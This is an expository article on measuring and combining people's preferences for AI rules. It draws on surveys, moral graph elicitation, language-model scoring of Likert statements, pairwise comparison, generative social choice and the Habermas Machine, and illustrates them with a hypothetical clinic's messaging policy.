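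In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic about how strongly they worried about possible harms from AI (*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic 2026). Respondents flagged the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic then counted everyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried. By this measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation.

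Anthropic found little division by party, region or education, and wrote that disagreement was "largely only in the intensity of people's views". But its headline percentages omit intensity. If 64% of people in one state were somewhat worried and 64% in another were as worried as the scale allowed, both states would have the same figure. The ratings would be more useful for a group decision, but they would still not be utilities, because one can't tell from a 5 for job loss how much a person would give up to prevent it, or whether their 5 means the same as someone else's.

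The survey also helps interpret the 81,000 interviews. About 25% of North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern, while 54% of survey respondents who used AI at work every day said job loss worried them when they saw it on a list. The two groups are not identical, but the gap is so large that the question format probably explains much of it. Many people who do not mention a concern in an interview may still have it, so a model that scores Ana's utilities from a transcript should not treat her as indifferent to an issue just because she did not mention it.

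The heaviest users of AI were also less worried than the public about every harm on the list. This suggests that consulting only Claude users will understate how much the public worries about AI.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot interviewer to find the values behind people's opinions, and then to learn which values people consider wiser. They call the method moral graph elicitation. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the project, OpenAI funded the first trial, which had 500 participants chosen to represent the US population.

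Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks for advice. GPT-4 asked the participant what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good the rule protected, or asked them to describe a similar choice in their own life and what they had paid attention to.

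GPT-4 used this to write a "values card", a short list of things the person looks for in such a choice because they matter in themselves. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, the card could include whether it allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open, which is a practical matter. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% ended up with a card, including people who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

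Participants compared the values by reading stories that GPT-4 wrote about an imaginary person who moves from one value to another. They judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers picked the winning values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A value scores higher when the arrows pointing to it come from high-scoring values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A. A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, but with PageRank's usual settings D scores 47%, A 34% and B 18%, because the arrow from B to A also raises D's score.

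Klingefjord and colleagues reject the more familiar ways of combining preferences. They argue that averaging ignores people's different situations and holds back those who have learned the most. They also rule out bargaining at this scale, because the parties would have to know which trade-offs everyone else would accept. Interviews like Ana's can collect that information, so the second objection now seems to be mostly about the cost of collecting it.

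About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair. In the abortion scenario, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is thin evidence for a general claim. They had told GPT-4 to write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom, which probably made people more likely to agree. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

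The method has a definite aggregation rule, but it does not measure how strongly people care about the options. Ana might agree that Ben's concern for keeping relatives informed is wiser than her own wish for secrecy, and still lose far more than Ben if the clinic shared her messages. A values card could help at an earlier stage. If Ana's card included being the first to tell her family any news, the clinic might add a policy under which the assistant helps her write to them herself. The clinic would then have to ask her how much she valued that policy.

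### From answers to rules

The consultations differ as much in what the companies did with the answers as in how they collected them.

| Consultation | Evidence of strength | How the answers were combined | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None (agree, disagree or pass) | Product of agreement across groups | An experimental model |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | None (wiser or not) | PageRank | A graph for use in later training |
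| OpenAI, rankings | Order of four answers | Comparison with the Model Spec, then internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic, interviews | Attitude to AI overall, from 1 to 7 | Counts and averages | Plans for further research |
| Anthropic, survey | Worry about each harm, on five points | Percentages | A baseline for later surveys |

The planned next step was to train a model on the moral graph, and Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a $5,550 grant for fine-tuning an open model.

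The companies have not promised to treat the results as binding. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe, and put avoiding overreliance on systems that nobody fully understands at the top. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that OpenAI had agreed to join a discussion with participants, consider the findings and respond to them.

In December 2025, Anthropic's interviewer told people that their answers would "help shape how we think about AI in everyday life", according to a transcript that one participant published as *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*. The company had also said it would use the findings to improve its models and services. In its report on the interviews, Anthropic says they inform how it builds Claude and announces a follow-up study on users' wellbeing, but does not identify any rule it changed as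 a result. More generally, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says the company turns such research into changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations and better products.

Anthropic published several studies about work in the second half of 2026. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews about how businesses are adapting to AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October report that compares the views of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 American adults. Employees still write most of the rules for models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models, but McMullan and Frazier note that no democratic process produced it and that no independent body settles disputes about its meaning.

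Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The other 85% may care whether outsiders can check how the answers were used. Huang and colleagues published the votes and the code used to create the constitution, so anyone can recalculate which statements passed the threshold. OpenAI also published its participants' responses, but outsiders cannot rerun the internal review in which it decided which responses would change the Model Spec.

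## Turning statements of how much someone cares into numbers

Ben tells the interviewing model that he would "slightly prefer" the assistant always to share a patient's messages. To fill in its table, the clinic needs a number for the gap between his utilities for Y and X, which he hasn't given. Suppose the clinic had also reached Chen, who said the same. Ana's gap is 10 points in the other direction, so X has a higher utilitarian sum than Y only if Ben's and Chen's gaps total less than 10.

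The compromise, M, leaves even less room for error. In the clinic's table, M is halfway between X and Y for both Ben and Chen. If it stays halfway as their gaps grow, M beats X once the two gaps total more than 6, and Y beats M once they total more than 14.

| Meaning of "slightly prefer" | Sum for X | Sum for M | Sum for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points each | 17 | 16 | 11 | X |
| 3.3 points each | 17 | 17.3 | 13.7 | M |
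| 5 points each | 17 | 19 | 17 | M |

The clinic could change its policy just by changing the number it assigns to "slightly". M has the highest Nash product in all three rows, so a clinic that chooses by Nash product could use a rougher translation from words to numbers in this case.

### Adverbs as multipliers

Psychologists were already looking for a numerical rule for such words in the 1950s. *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955) proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of others. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, then used a survey to show that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of the intensity people perceive in an adjective. For example, if "slightly" multiplies intensity by a half, and "worried" has an intensity of 4 and "terrified" 8, then "slightly worried" has an intensity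 of 2 and "slightly terrified" 4. The adverb has no value of its own, so the clinic would still need to know how much Ben means by "prefer".

*Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (Bennett and Goodman, 2015) suggests instead that listeners infer an adverb's strength from how much effort it takes to use, for instance because it is long or rare. On this account, "extremely" should carry less weight when someone uses it about everything.

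Researchers often skip these questions and give the words evenly spaced codes. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) codes people's judgments of whether two texts are similar as 0 for "very dissimilar", 0.33 for "slightly dissimilar", 0.67 for "slightly similar" and 1 for "very similar". These codes make "slightly" a third as strong as "very", measured from the midpoint. If the clinic did the same and treated a 10-point gap as the strongest preference, Ben and Chen would get 3.3 points each and M would win, although nothing Ben said supports choosing 3.3 over 2.

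### Asking a model for the score

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it Ben's whole answer, describe the scale and ask for a number. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), who work for a text-analytics company, tested this in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*. About 10,000 baseball fans had rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then explained their rating in writing. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the explanations. It predicted the rating exactly for 36% of the fans and within one point for 67%.

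The predictions were about one point too low on average, and 1.6 points too low for fans who had given a 7 or an 8. People who had enjoyed the day often wrote about what went wrong. One fan gave a 10 but complained about paying $40 for parking, and GPT-4.1 predicted a 5. Ana might likewise value M at 7 but spend most of her answer on her father. A score 1.6 points too low would then put M at 5.4, and X would have the higher Nash product, 120 to 108.

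Running the model again would not expose this error, because GPT-4.1 gave the same text the same score 87% of the time. The model's own label for how clear the text was would be more useful, because its predictions were within one point for 82% of the texts it labeled clear but for only 47% of the rest. An interviewing model that finds Ana's answer unclear can still ask her another question. The clinic could also correct for the average error, but it would need some patients' own numbers to estimate it, since the correction for baseball fans might not suit patients.

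*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports a similar bias in psychiatric interviews. A model scoring symptoms from open interviews underestimated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations. With transcripts of structured clinical interviews, it did better on the symptoms that patients describe themselves. This suggests that the clinic's interviewer should ask people directly how much they care, instead of leaving a model to infer it afterwards.

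Direct scores also tend to bunch on a few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five open models score political texts, including survey answers about immigration, from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the texts in a set of campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8. Bunching does limited harm if the clinic only needs to know who cares more, but the utilitarian sum depends on how much more they care.

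A partial remedy uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score s:

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 2, 30% to 3 and 10% to 5, the weighted average is 2.6, while the most likely score is 2. Using the average usually improved the scores, but it hardly changed those from Llama 3.3 70B, which assigned almost all the probability to one score each time. Many commercial models do not provide all of these probabilities.

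### How models interpret "slightly" and "possible"

Even when a model gives a definite number, the number may not reflect differences between words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, and asked it to set the percentage of their time. The size of the increase was described with one of ten words, from "slightly" and "somewhat" up to "drastically". Tabach tested whether stronger words led to larger numbers across 6,620 runs, some of which also stated the current percentage.

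When no starting point was stated, the typical answer was 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". "Moderately" got a lower answer, 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as a request for restraint. The strongest words got 70%, so the order was broadly right at the top of the scale. If a model scoring Ben's statement also chose the midpoint, he would get 5 points out of 10, as in the last row of the clinic's table.

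The starting percentage often mattered more than the word. When architects already spent 75% of their time on innovation, all ten words typically led to 80%. At 89%, "drastically" usually produced a small increase, while "dramatically" almost always produced no change. The word had more influence when the starting percentage was low.

Tabach tested only one model and had no human answers to compare with the model's. People may not distinguish "slightly" from "marginally" either. Choosing the size of a change is also a different task from judging how much someone cares. But the effect of context is a good reason to score Ben's statement without showing the model Ana's 10, and to keep the rest of the prompt the same for everyone.

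Researchers have been collecting human data on words for probability for longer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 models gave to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order but gave most of them higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because people tend to take "possible" to mean either close to 0% or close to 50%.

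Such differences would matter in a lottery between "never" and "always", like the one Ana considered. Suppose the model interviewing her had described the odds in words, and she was undecided when "never" was "possible". M would be worth 3.7 to her if "possible" meant 37%, and 5.1 if it meant 51%. The model should therefore state the odds as numbers, as it did in her interview.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15, and Llama 3 8B by almost 28. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of about 25 points. A system that summarizes Ben's interview and then scores the summary could lose information in the same way. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but did not remove the upward bias.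 When asked to explain its answers, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale.

The expressions in this study had no context. Earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that models give the same expression a higher probability when they treat the statement it describes as true, and that this effect is much smaller in people. A model whose answers strongly favor privacy might overestimate how strongly Ana feels about it, although none of these studies tested that.

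### Matching the statement to written anchors

Another procedure compares texts instead of asking a language model for a number. The clinic writes an anchor sentence for each point on a scale, then measures how similar Ben's statement is to each one. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and measures how close their directions are, with 1 meaning the same direction.

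Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, convert these similarities into probabilities:

P(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σ (s(k) − s_min)

In this formula, s(r) is the statement's similarity to the anchor for rating r, s_min is the lowest similarity to any anchor, and the sum is over all ratings k. Suppose the anchors run from "I don't mind which policy we choose" (1) to "I could not accept the other policy" (5), and Ben's statement has similarities of 0.60, 0.68, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58. The probabilities are then 8%, 42%, 33%, 17% and 0%, and the average rating is 2.6. Without subtracting the lowest similarity, every rating would have a probability between 18% and 22%, because sentences on the same topic have similar embeddings whatever opinion they express.

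Maier and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive, tested the method on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a personal care product. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to act as consumers with the same age, income and other characteristics as the respondents. The simulated consumers either gave a number directly or wrote a short statement. The researchers scored each statement both by asking the same model for a rating and by matching the statement to anchors.

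The study measured success in two ways. Correlation attainment measures how well the method recovers which products people liked more. It divides the correlation between simulated and real average ratings by the correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the real respondents. Distributional similarity compares how often each rating occurs. If 30% of real consumers and 80% of simulated ones gave a rating of 3 or lower, and no other cutoff showed a larger difference, the similarity would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

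| | GPT-4o, attainment | GPT-4o, similarity | Gemini, attainment | Gemini, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given directly | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Statement rated by the model | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Statement matched to anchors | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

Simulated consumers who gave a number directly usually chose 3, while most real people chose 4 or 5. Having them write a statement first helped, however the researchers scored the statement. The last two rows are the relevant comparison for the clinic because Ben has already made his statement. The anchors gave more realistic distributions with both models, but they recovered people's preferences among products better only with GPT-4o.

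Maier and colleagues scored only text from simulated consumers, so their study is indirect evidence about how the method would work on real speech. The simulated statements were much more detailed than the real respondents' comments, some of which were as short as "It's good". Both measures also describe groups, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but the clinic needs the right number for Ben. A realistic distribution also doesn't mean that the ratings are informative. When the researchers gave Gemini no details about the person it was playing, distributional similarity rose to 0.91 but correlation attainment fell to about 50%.

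Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the method on 69 short statements that people had written, each to express a particular rating. When asked for a rating, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the intended one 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. Matching to anchors gave the intended rating 67% of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another. Vera Pichardo argues for anchors because they keep a language model from grading its own writing, which is not a concern when Ben wrote the text.

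In a pilot with 17 statements, rewording the anchors from formal sentences such as "I am somewhat satisfied" to everyday descriptions raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. Statements about importance, which come closest to what the clinic wants to measure, were the hardest, and each embedding model got only three of nine right. On this evidence, a clinic with real statements should prefer a direct rating, though the test was small and its statements were tidier than most people's speech.

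### Judging statements in pairs

People are often more consistent when they compare things than when they score them one at a time. Mohammad (2017), in *Word Affect Intensities*, points out that one person might give a word a 7.9 where another gives it a 6.2, and that people favor different parts of a scale. Mohammad instead showed people four words and asked, for example, which conveyed the most anger and which the least. Each word's score was the share of times people chose it as the most intense minus the share of times they chose it as the least. Scores calculated from two random halves of the answers had a correlation above 0.9.

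A language model can compare statements in a similar way. It receives two statements and picks the one that expresses the stronger preference, then does so again with the order reversed, since models may favor a text because of its position. The Bradley–Terry model, which earlier described Ben's choices between policies, can then assign each statement a score z:

P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

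Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose another nurse's statement, "It would make my shifts much easier", beats Ben's "I'd slightly prefer it" in 75% of comparisons, and Ana's "My father must not find out" beats the other nurse's in 75%. The scores in each pair differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Ana's statement therefore scores about 2.2 above Ben's and should beat it 90% of the time.

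These scores have no natural zero, and their unit depends on how consistently the language model chooses. If Ana's statement beat Ben's every time and there were no other statements, the best-fitting difference between their scores would be infinite. The method therefore needs statements of intermediate strength, or a limit on how far apart the scores can be. The clinic would also have to convert the scores into utilities. If it knew that Ben's statement meant a gap of 2 points and Ana's a gap of 10, it could calculate a gap of 6 for the other nurse, but Ben's gap is what the clinic was trying to find.

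Licht and colleagues compared this procedure with direct scoring, using reference scores that they fitted to human readers' comparisons. With five examples in the prompt and averaging over probabilities, direct scores from Qwen 2.5 72B ranked the texts better than its pairwise judgments in all three datasets. For the answers about immigration, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.87 for direct scores and 0.84 for pairwise judgments. But the pairwise method's scores had smaller errors in two of the three datasets, and the size of the errors matters more than the ranking when scores are added up. The reference scores also came from a Bradley–Terry model, which may have given the pairwise method an advantage.

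Comparing every pair of the 334 immigration answers would take 55,611 comparisons, although a sample of the pairs can be enough. The reference scores measure how worried the answers sounded to readers, and the people who wrote the answers had no chance to correct the scores.

A Bradley–Terry model can also be fitted to comparisons of recordings. *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) uses the sound and articulation of speech to judge which of two sessions shows more severe symptoms, then fits the model to these judgments to rank the sessions. Comparing recorded interviews this way might pick up Ana's tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out, but strong preferences may not affect speech in the same way as severe symptoms.

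### Reading the number off a trade-off

The clinic can also avoid having to turn "slightly" into a number. The interviewing model picks a burden whose value to Ben is already known and asks how much of it he would accept, at most, to get Y instead of X. An extra hour of paperwork is 4 points worse for Ben, as in the earlier example, so if every minute counts equally, an answer of 15 minutes means he values Y 1 point more than X, and an answer of 45 minutes means 3 points more.

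In reply to the language model's questions, Ben says he would still choose Y if it came with 15 extra minutes of paperwork, but not if it came with 45. Each 15 minutes counts as one point, so his gap is between 1 and 3 points. He can't decide at 30 minutes, so the model records a gap of 2. Ana's lottery worked in the same way, with the chance of her worst outcome in place of the extra paperwork. The language model only has to classify each answer as a yes, a no or a hesitation, and Ben can check the arithmetic.

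The result depends on which sacrifice the model chooses. Fifteen minutes of paperwork may hardly bother Ben, but another fifteen could make him miss his train, so the minutes would not count equally. Similarly, $20 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Hypothetical sacrifices are also easy to accept, and people who know how the clinic will use their answers may overstate what they would give up.

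Chen does no paperwork for the clinic, so the model would need to use a different burden for Chen, such as time spent phoning the clinic for news. Each person's trade-off would then fit that person's scale, but the clinic would still be assuming that a point means the same for Ben as for Chen.

Trade-off questions take longer to answer than a single rating, so the clinic should ask only about amounts that could change its decision. X has the highest total if Ben's and Chen's gaps are both below 3 points, so the clinic needs to ask Ben only one question, about 45 minutes of paperwork.

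### The same words from different people

Ben and Chen both said "slightly prefer", but they may not have meant the same amount. If Ben's gap is 2 points and Chen's is 5, M has the higher total, 17.5 to 17. A model that scored only their words would give them the same gap.

Some people habitually understate, so "I'd rather you didn't" can be a mild wish from one patient and a firm refusal from another. Vera Pichardo found that understatement and indirect wording were among the main causes of errors when matching statements to anchors. Jokes also cause errors. One baseball fan who wrote of having "loved the strain in my neck" rated the day a 10, but GPT-4.1 predicted a 3.

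These habits can vary with language and culture. Cliff (1960), in *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups*, extended the work on multipliers to groups abroad, including English and French subjects, and concluded that the method might help explore how languages are similar and different. It is risky to assume that a translated adverb keeps its strength. The texts that Licht and colleagues used were all in English and about US politics, and Mohammad asked people to choose the answer that most native English speakers would choose. Both sets of results describe typical usage in a particular group, and any one patient's usage may differ.

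Fluency can also affect word choice. Someone speaking a second language may know "very" but not "marginally", and so sound more certain than they are. A fluent or talkative person gives the model more information, including more complaints that could lower a score. Wuttke and colleagues found that people say more when they speak than when they type, so the interview format matters too. Vera Pichardo simulated five writing styles and found that direct ratings and anchor ratings differed most for the detailed, analytical writer and least for the informal one, but the variation between styles could have been due to chance.

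Readers who resemble the speaker identify the speaker's emotions only slightly better than other readers do. In a study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), 123 social media users in the United States labeled the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Other people and five language models then tried to identify the same emotions. A score of 1 meant finding every emotion the author reported and adding no others. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on average, other readers 0.28 and the models 0.40. Telling the models about the author's background improved their results only slightly. The scores measure how well readers and models named emotions, not how well they judged the strength of those emotions.

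Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to adjust for differences in how people use a scale. Maier and colleagues mention them as a precedent for their anchor sentences. Each person describes their own situation and also responds to the same short, invented cases. For example, the interviewing model could ask Ben and Chen how much they would mind if a pharmacy lost a prescription and they had to return the next day. If Ben says it would be "awful" and Chen says it would be "slightly annoying", then "slightly" probably means a stronger feeling when Chen says it than when Ben does. This works only if the two would mind the wasted trip about equally. A case about a relative reading private messages would be a poor choice, because people's real feelings about it differ as much as their words do.

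## Predicting how an interviewed person values options never discussed

After Ana's interview, Ben proposes a fourth policy (E), under which the assistant would share a patient's messages with family only in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to answer. The clinic has a transcript in which Ana talks about her father, her sister and the other three policies, but nobody has asked her about E. A language model could use what she said to estimate the missing number for how much she values E.

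Suppose Ben values E at 5 and Chen values it at 4, the same as "ask first". The winner then depends on Ana.

| Ana's utility for E | Sum for E | Winner by sum | Product for E | Winner by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | X (17) | 120 | M (140) |
| 7.5 | 16.5 | X (17) | 150 | E |
| 9 | 18 | E | 180 | E |

An error of a point and a half in the estimate can therefore change the clinic's policy.

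### Two queries and a guarantee

The same gap appears on a larger scale when the options are texts that nobody has written yet. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) first assume that a language model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and prove what a procedure that uses those answers would guarantee. They then measure how well a real model answers the queries.

Their example is a survey in which people write down their opinions on an issue. The procedure returns a slate, a short list of statements that should represent everyone in proportion. Each person i has a utility u_i(α) for every possible statement α, and the procedure learns about these utilities through the two queries:

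DISC(i, α) = u_i(α)

GEN(S, r) = the statement whose r-th highest utility among the people in S is as large as possible

DISC, the discriminative query, predicts how much one person would like one statement, which is what the clinic wants to know about Ana and E. GEN, the generative query, produces a statement that at least r people in the group S would rate highly. If r is 1, the statement needs to suit only one person, but if r is the size of the group, it must make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

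With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure generates the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, adds it to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and starts again with the other 80. A smaller case has four patients, two places on the slate and only three possible statements, which the patients rate from 0 to 6:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Second-highest rating |
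|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never share | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask first | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Always share | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Each statement has to represent two patients, so the procedure compares statements by their second-highest rating. "Never share" wins the first round, and the procedure sets aside patients 1 and 2. "Ask first" wins the second round because its lower rating from the remaining two patients is 3, compared with 2 for "always share". The procedure doesn't use total ratings, which would have favored "always share" by 8 to 7.

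Fish and colleagues prove that such a slate never neglects a large group that agrees. In the case with 100 people, a neglected group would be 20 or more people who all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, and all rate the statement that represents them below that level. Suppose such a group existed, and consider its first member to be set aside. The whole group was still present in that round, so GEN could have returned the statement they all rate that highly, which has at least 20 ratings at or above the level. The statement GEN did return must therefore have had at least 20 such ratings too. This member's rating was among the top 20, so it was also at or above the level, which contradicts the assumption.

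The procedure uses only the order of the ratings, so counting "excellently" as 5 or 50 makes no difference. But it assumes that one person's "excellently" is better than another's "well". With a slate of one statement, it becomes the egalitarian rule. A clinic that adds up utilities needs more from DISC, because the size of each gap matters.

A prompt for GEN also has to contain the opinions of everyone who does not yet have a statement, and a whole country's opinions would not fit. Shorter prompts can require exponentially many queries in the worst case. But if opinions follow some pattern, such as varying along a few dimensions, a random sample of people is almost always enough, and its size does not have to grow with the population.

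### Predicting views on abortion

Fish and colleagues implemented both queries with GPT-4o and tested them on 100 US residents' views on abortion policy. Participants answered four open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated how well each of five example statements captured it, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). They also explained their ratings. The median participant spent 26 minutes on this.

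To test DISC, the researchers hid one of a participant's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was still 83.3% when the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, so the popularity of some statements does not explain the result.

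On Ana's scale from 0 to 10, an error of the same relative size would be about 1.5 points, as large as the gaps between rows in the clinic's table. GPT-4o also had the participant's own ratings of four similar statements, so the test doesn't show how well it would have done with the text alone.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discourse, argues that models predict preferences over new statements poorly, especially on contested topics, where such predictions would be most useful. The direct measurement on abortion, one of the most contested topics, was encouraging, but few consultations collect so much information from each person.

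The full procedure then produced five statements, which the researchers showed to 100 other US residents. They assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

A slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step from the same survey responses did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". By the guarantee's standard, the largest group that would have preferred one of the other slate's statements had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the one-step slate, both far below the 20 needed for a violation. The people who judged the slates had not supplied the opinions used to write them. The trial is good evidence that five statements can cover most American views on abortion,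 but it gives little evidence of whether GPT-4o had understood any particular participant.

### When the answers are only roughly right

The guarantee assumes perfect answers, which no model gives. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee still holds when answers are approximate. They also limit the total number of words in the slate instead of fixing the number of statements.

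Their model of error has four parts. DISC is never wrong by more than β points. The statement from GEN has at least a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would have, although its supporters may rate it up to δ points lower. Because GPT-4o tends to write less than the word limit allows, the comparison is only with statements up to a share μ of that limit. The follow-up proves that the slate can then fail a group only if both of these conditions hold:

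size of the group ≥ its fair share × 1/(γμ)

shortfall of every member > 2β + δ

A member's shortfall is how far their rating of their assigned statement falls below the level at which the whole group rates some other statement. Suppose there are 100 people and five statements of equal length, β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. A neglected group would then need at least 25 members instead of 20, each with a shortfall of more than 2 points. The error in DISC counts twice because it can make the assigned statement look better than it is and the other statement look worse.

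Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm using such queries can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. Their bound on the size of the group is close to the best possible. The algorithm does not require the sizes of the errors as input, and these are usually unknown.

But β is the largest error for any person and any statement, while the 0.93 points measured for GPT-4o is an average. If GPT-4o is off by 3 points even once, 2β is 6, the full length of the rating scale, and the guarantee rules nothing out. In simulations with random errors, the procedure did much better than the worst case. Errors that always affect the same kind of person could do more harm than random ones.

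The follow-up's working system, PROSE, needs only a piece of text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat all four alternatives on every dataset. On the Bowling Green suggestions, its slate scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate GPT-4o wrote in one step.

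Real people wrote the texts, but GPT-4o generated the scores, using a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE. The two prompts' predictions were fairly weakly correlated, which Boehmer and colleagues present as a sign that the test was independent. It also means that the same model, given the same short texts, produced noticeably different predictions of what the writers would like, so at least one set of predictions must be inaccurate.

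### Predicted votes in the Habermas Machine

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. Each member writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A personalized reward model then predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member, then combines the rankings with a ranked-choice voting method. People then rank the top four drafts themselves, so real votes correct the predicted ones (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025).

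The experiments used groups of up to five real people in the UK. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than statements by human mediators, and the simulated election contributed more to this than any other part of the system. The reward model was small and dated, but it predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers trained it on people's actual rankings. A clinic that runs many consultations could likewise train a predictor on its patients' choices.

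Tessler and colleagues argue that a fair reward model must be equally accurate for everyone. If it mispredicts the rankings of people who write in non-standard English, the election counts their votes wrongly even though the voting rule treats everyone alike. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a clarifying question when the model's prediction is very uncertain.

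An earlier version of the system combined predicted agreement directly, using rules that ranged from the utilitarian sum to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. The researchers switched to rankings to avoid comparing how strongly different people agree, and because participants could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings would not suit the clinic, because Ana's might place E between X and M without showing whether she values E at more than the 8 points it needs to win under the sum.

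### Proxies that answer for workers, students and bidders

Some allocation systems need more answers from each person than most people would give. A language model can read a short description of someone's tastes and answer in their place.

The largest test with real people took place on Prolific, a platform where workers do short paid tasks. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, had 781 workers describe the tasks they liked and disliked, then rank 50 tasks. A language model used only the description to assign a utility to each task by considering lotteries, much as Ana did in her interview. The workers' rankings were a poor standard of comparison, because people sorted their favorites and left most other tasks in their initial random order. The model's utilities matched the rankings more closely for workers who put more effort into ranking.

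The researchers therefore simulated job markets with 50 workers each and allocated the tasks in three ways. In the first, workers picked in a random order according to their own rankings. In the second, everyone had an equal budget of imaginary money to spend on chances of getting tasks, guided by the model's utilities. In the third, each worker applied for a single task and risked getting nothing. Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks they had been given under these methods, without knowing which method each task came from.

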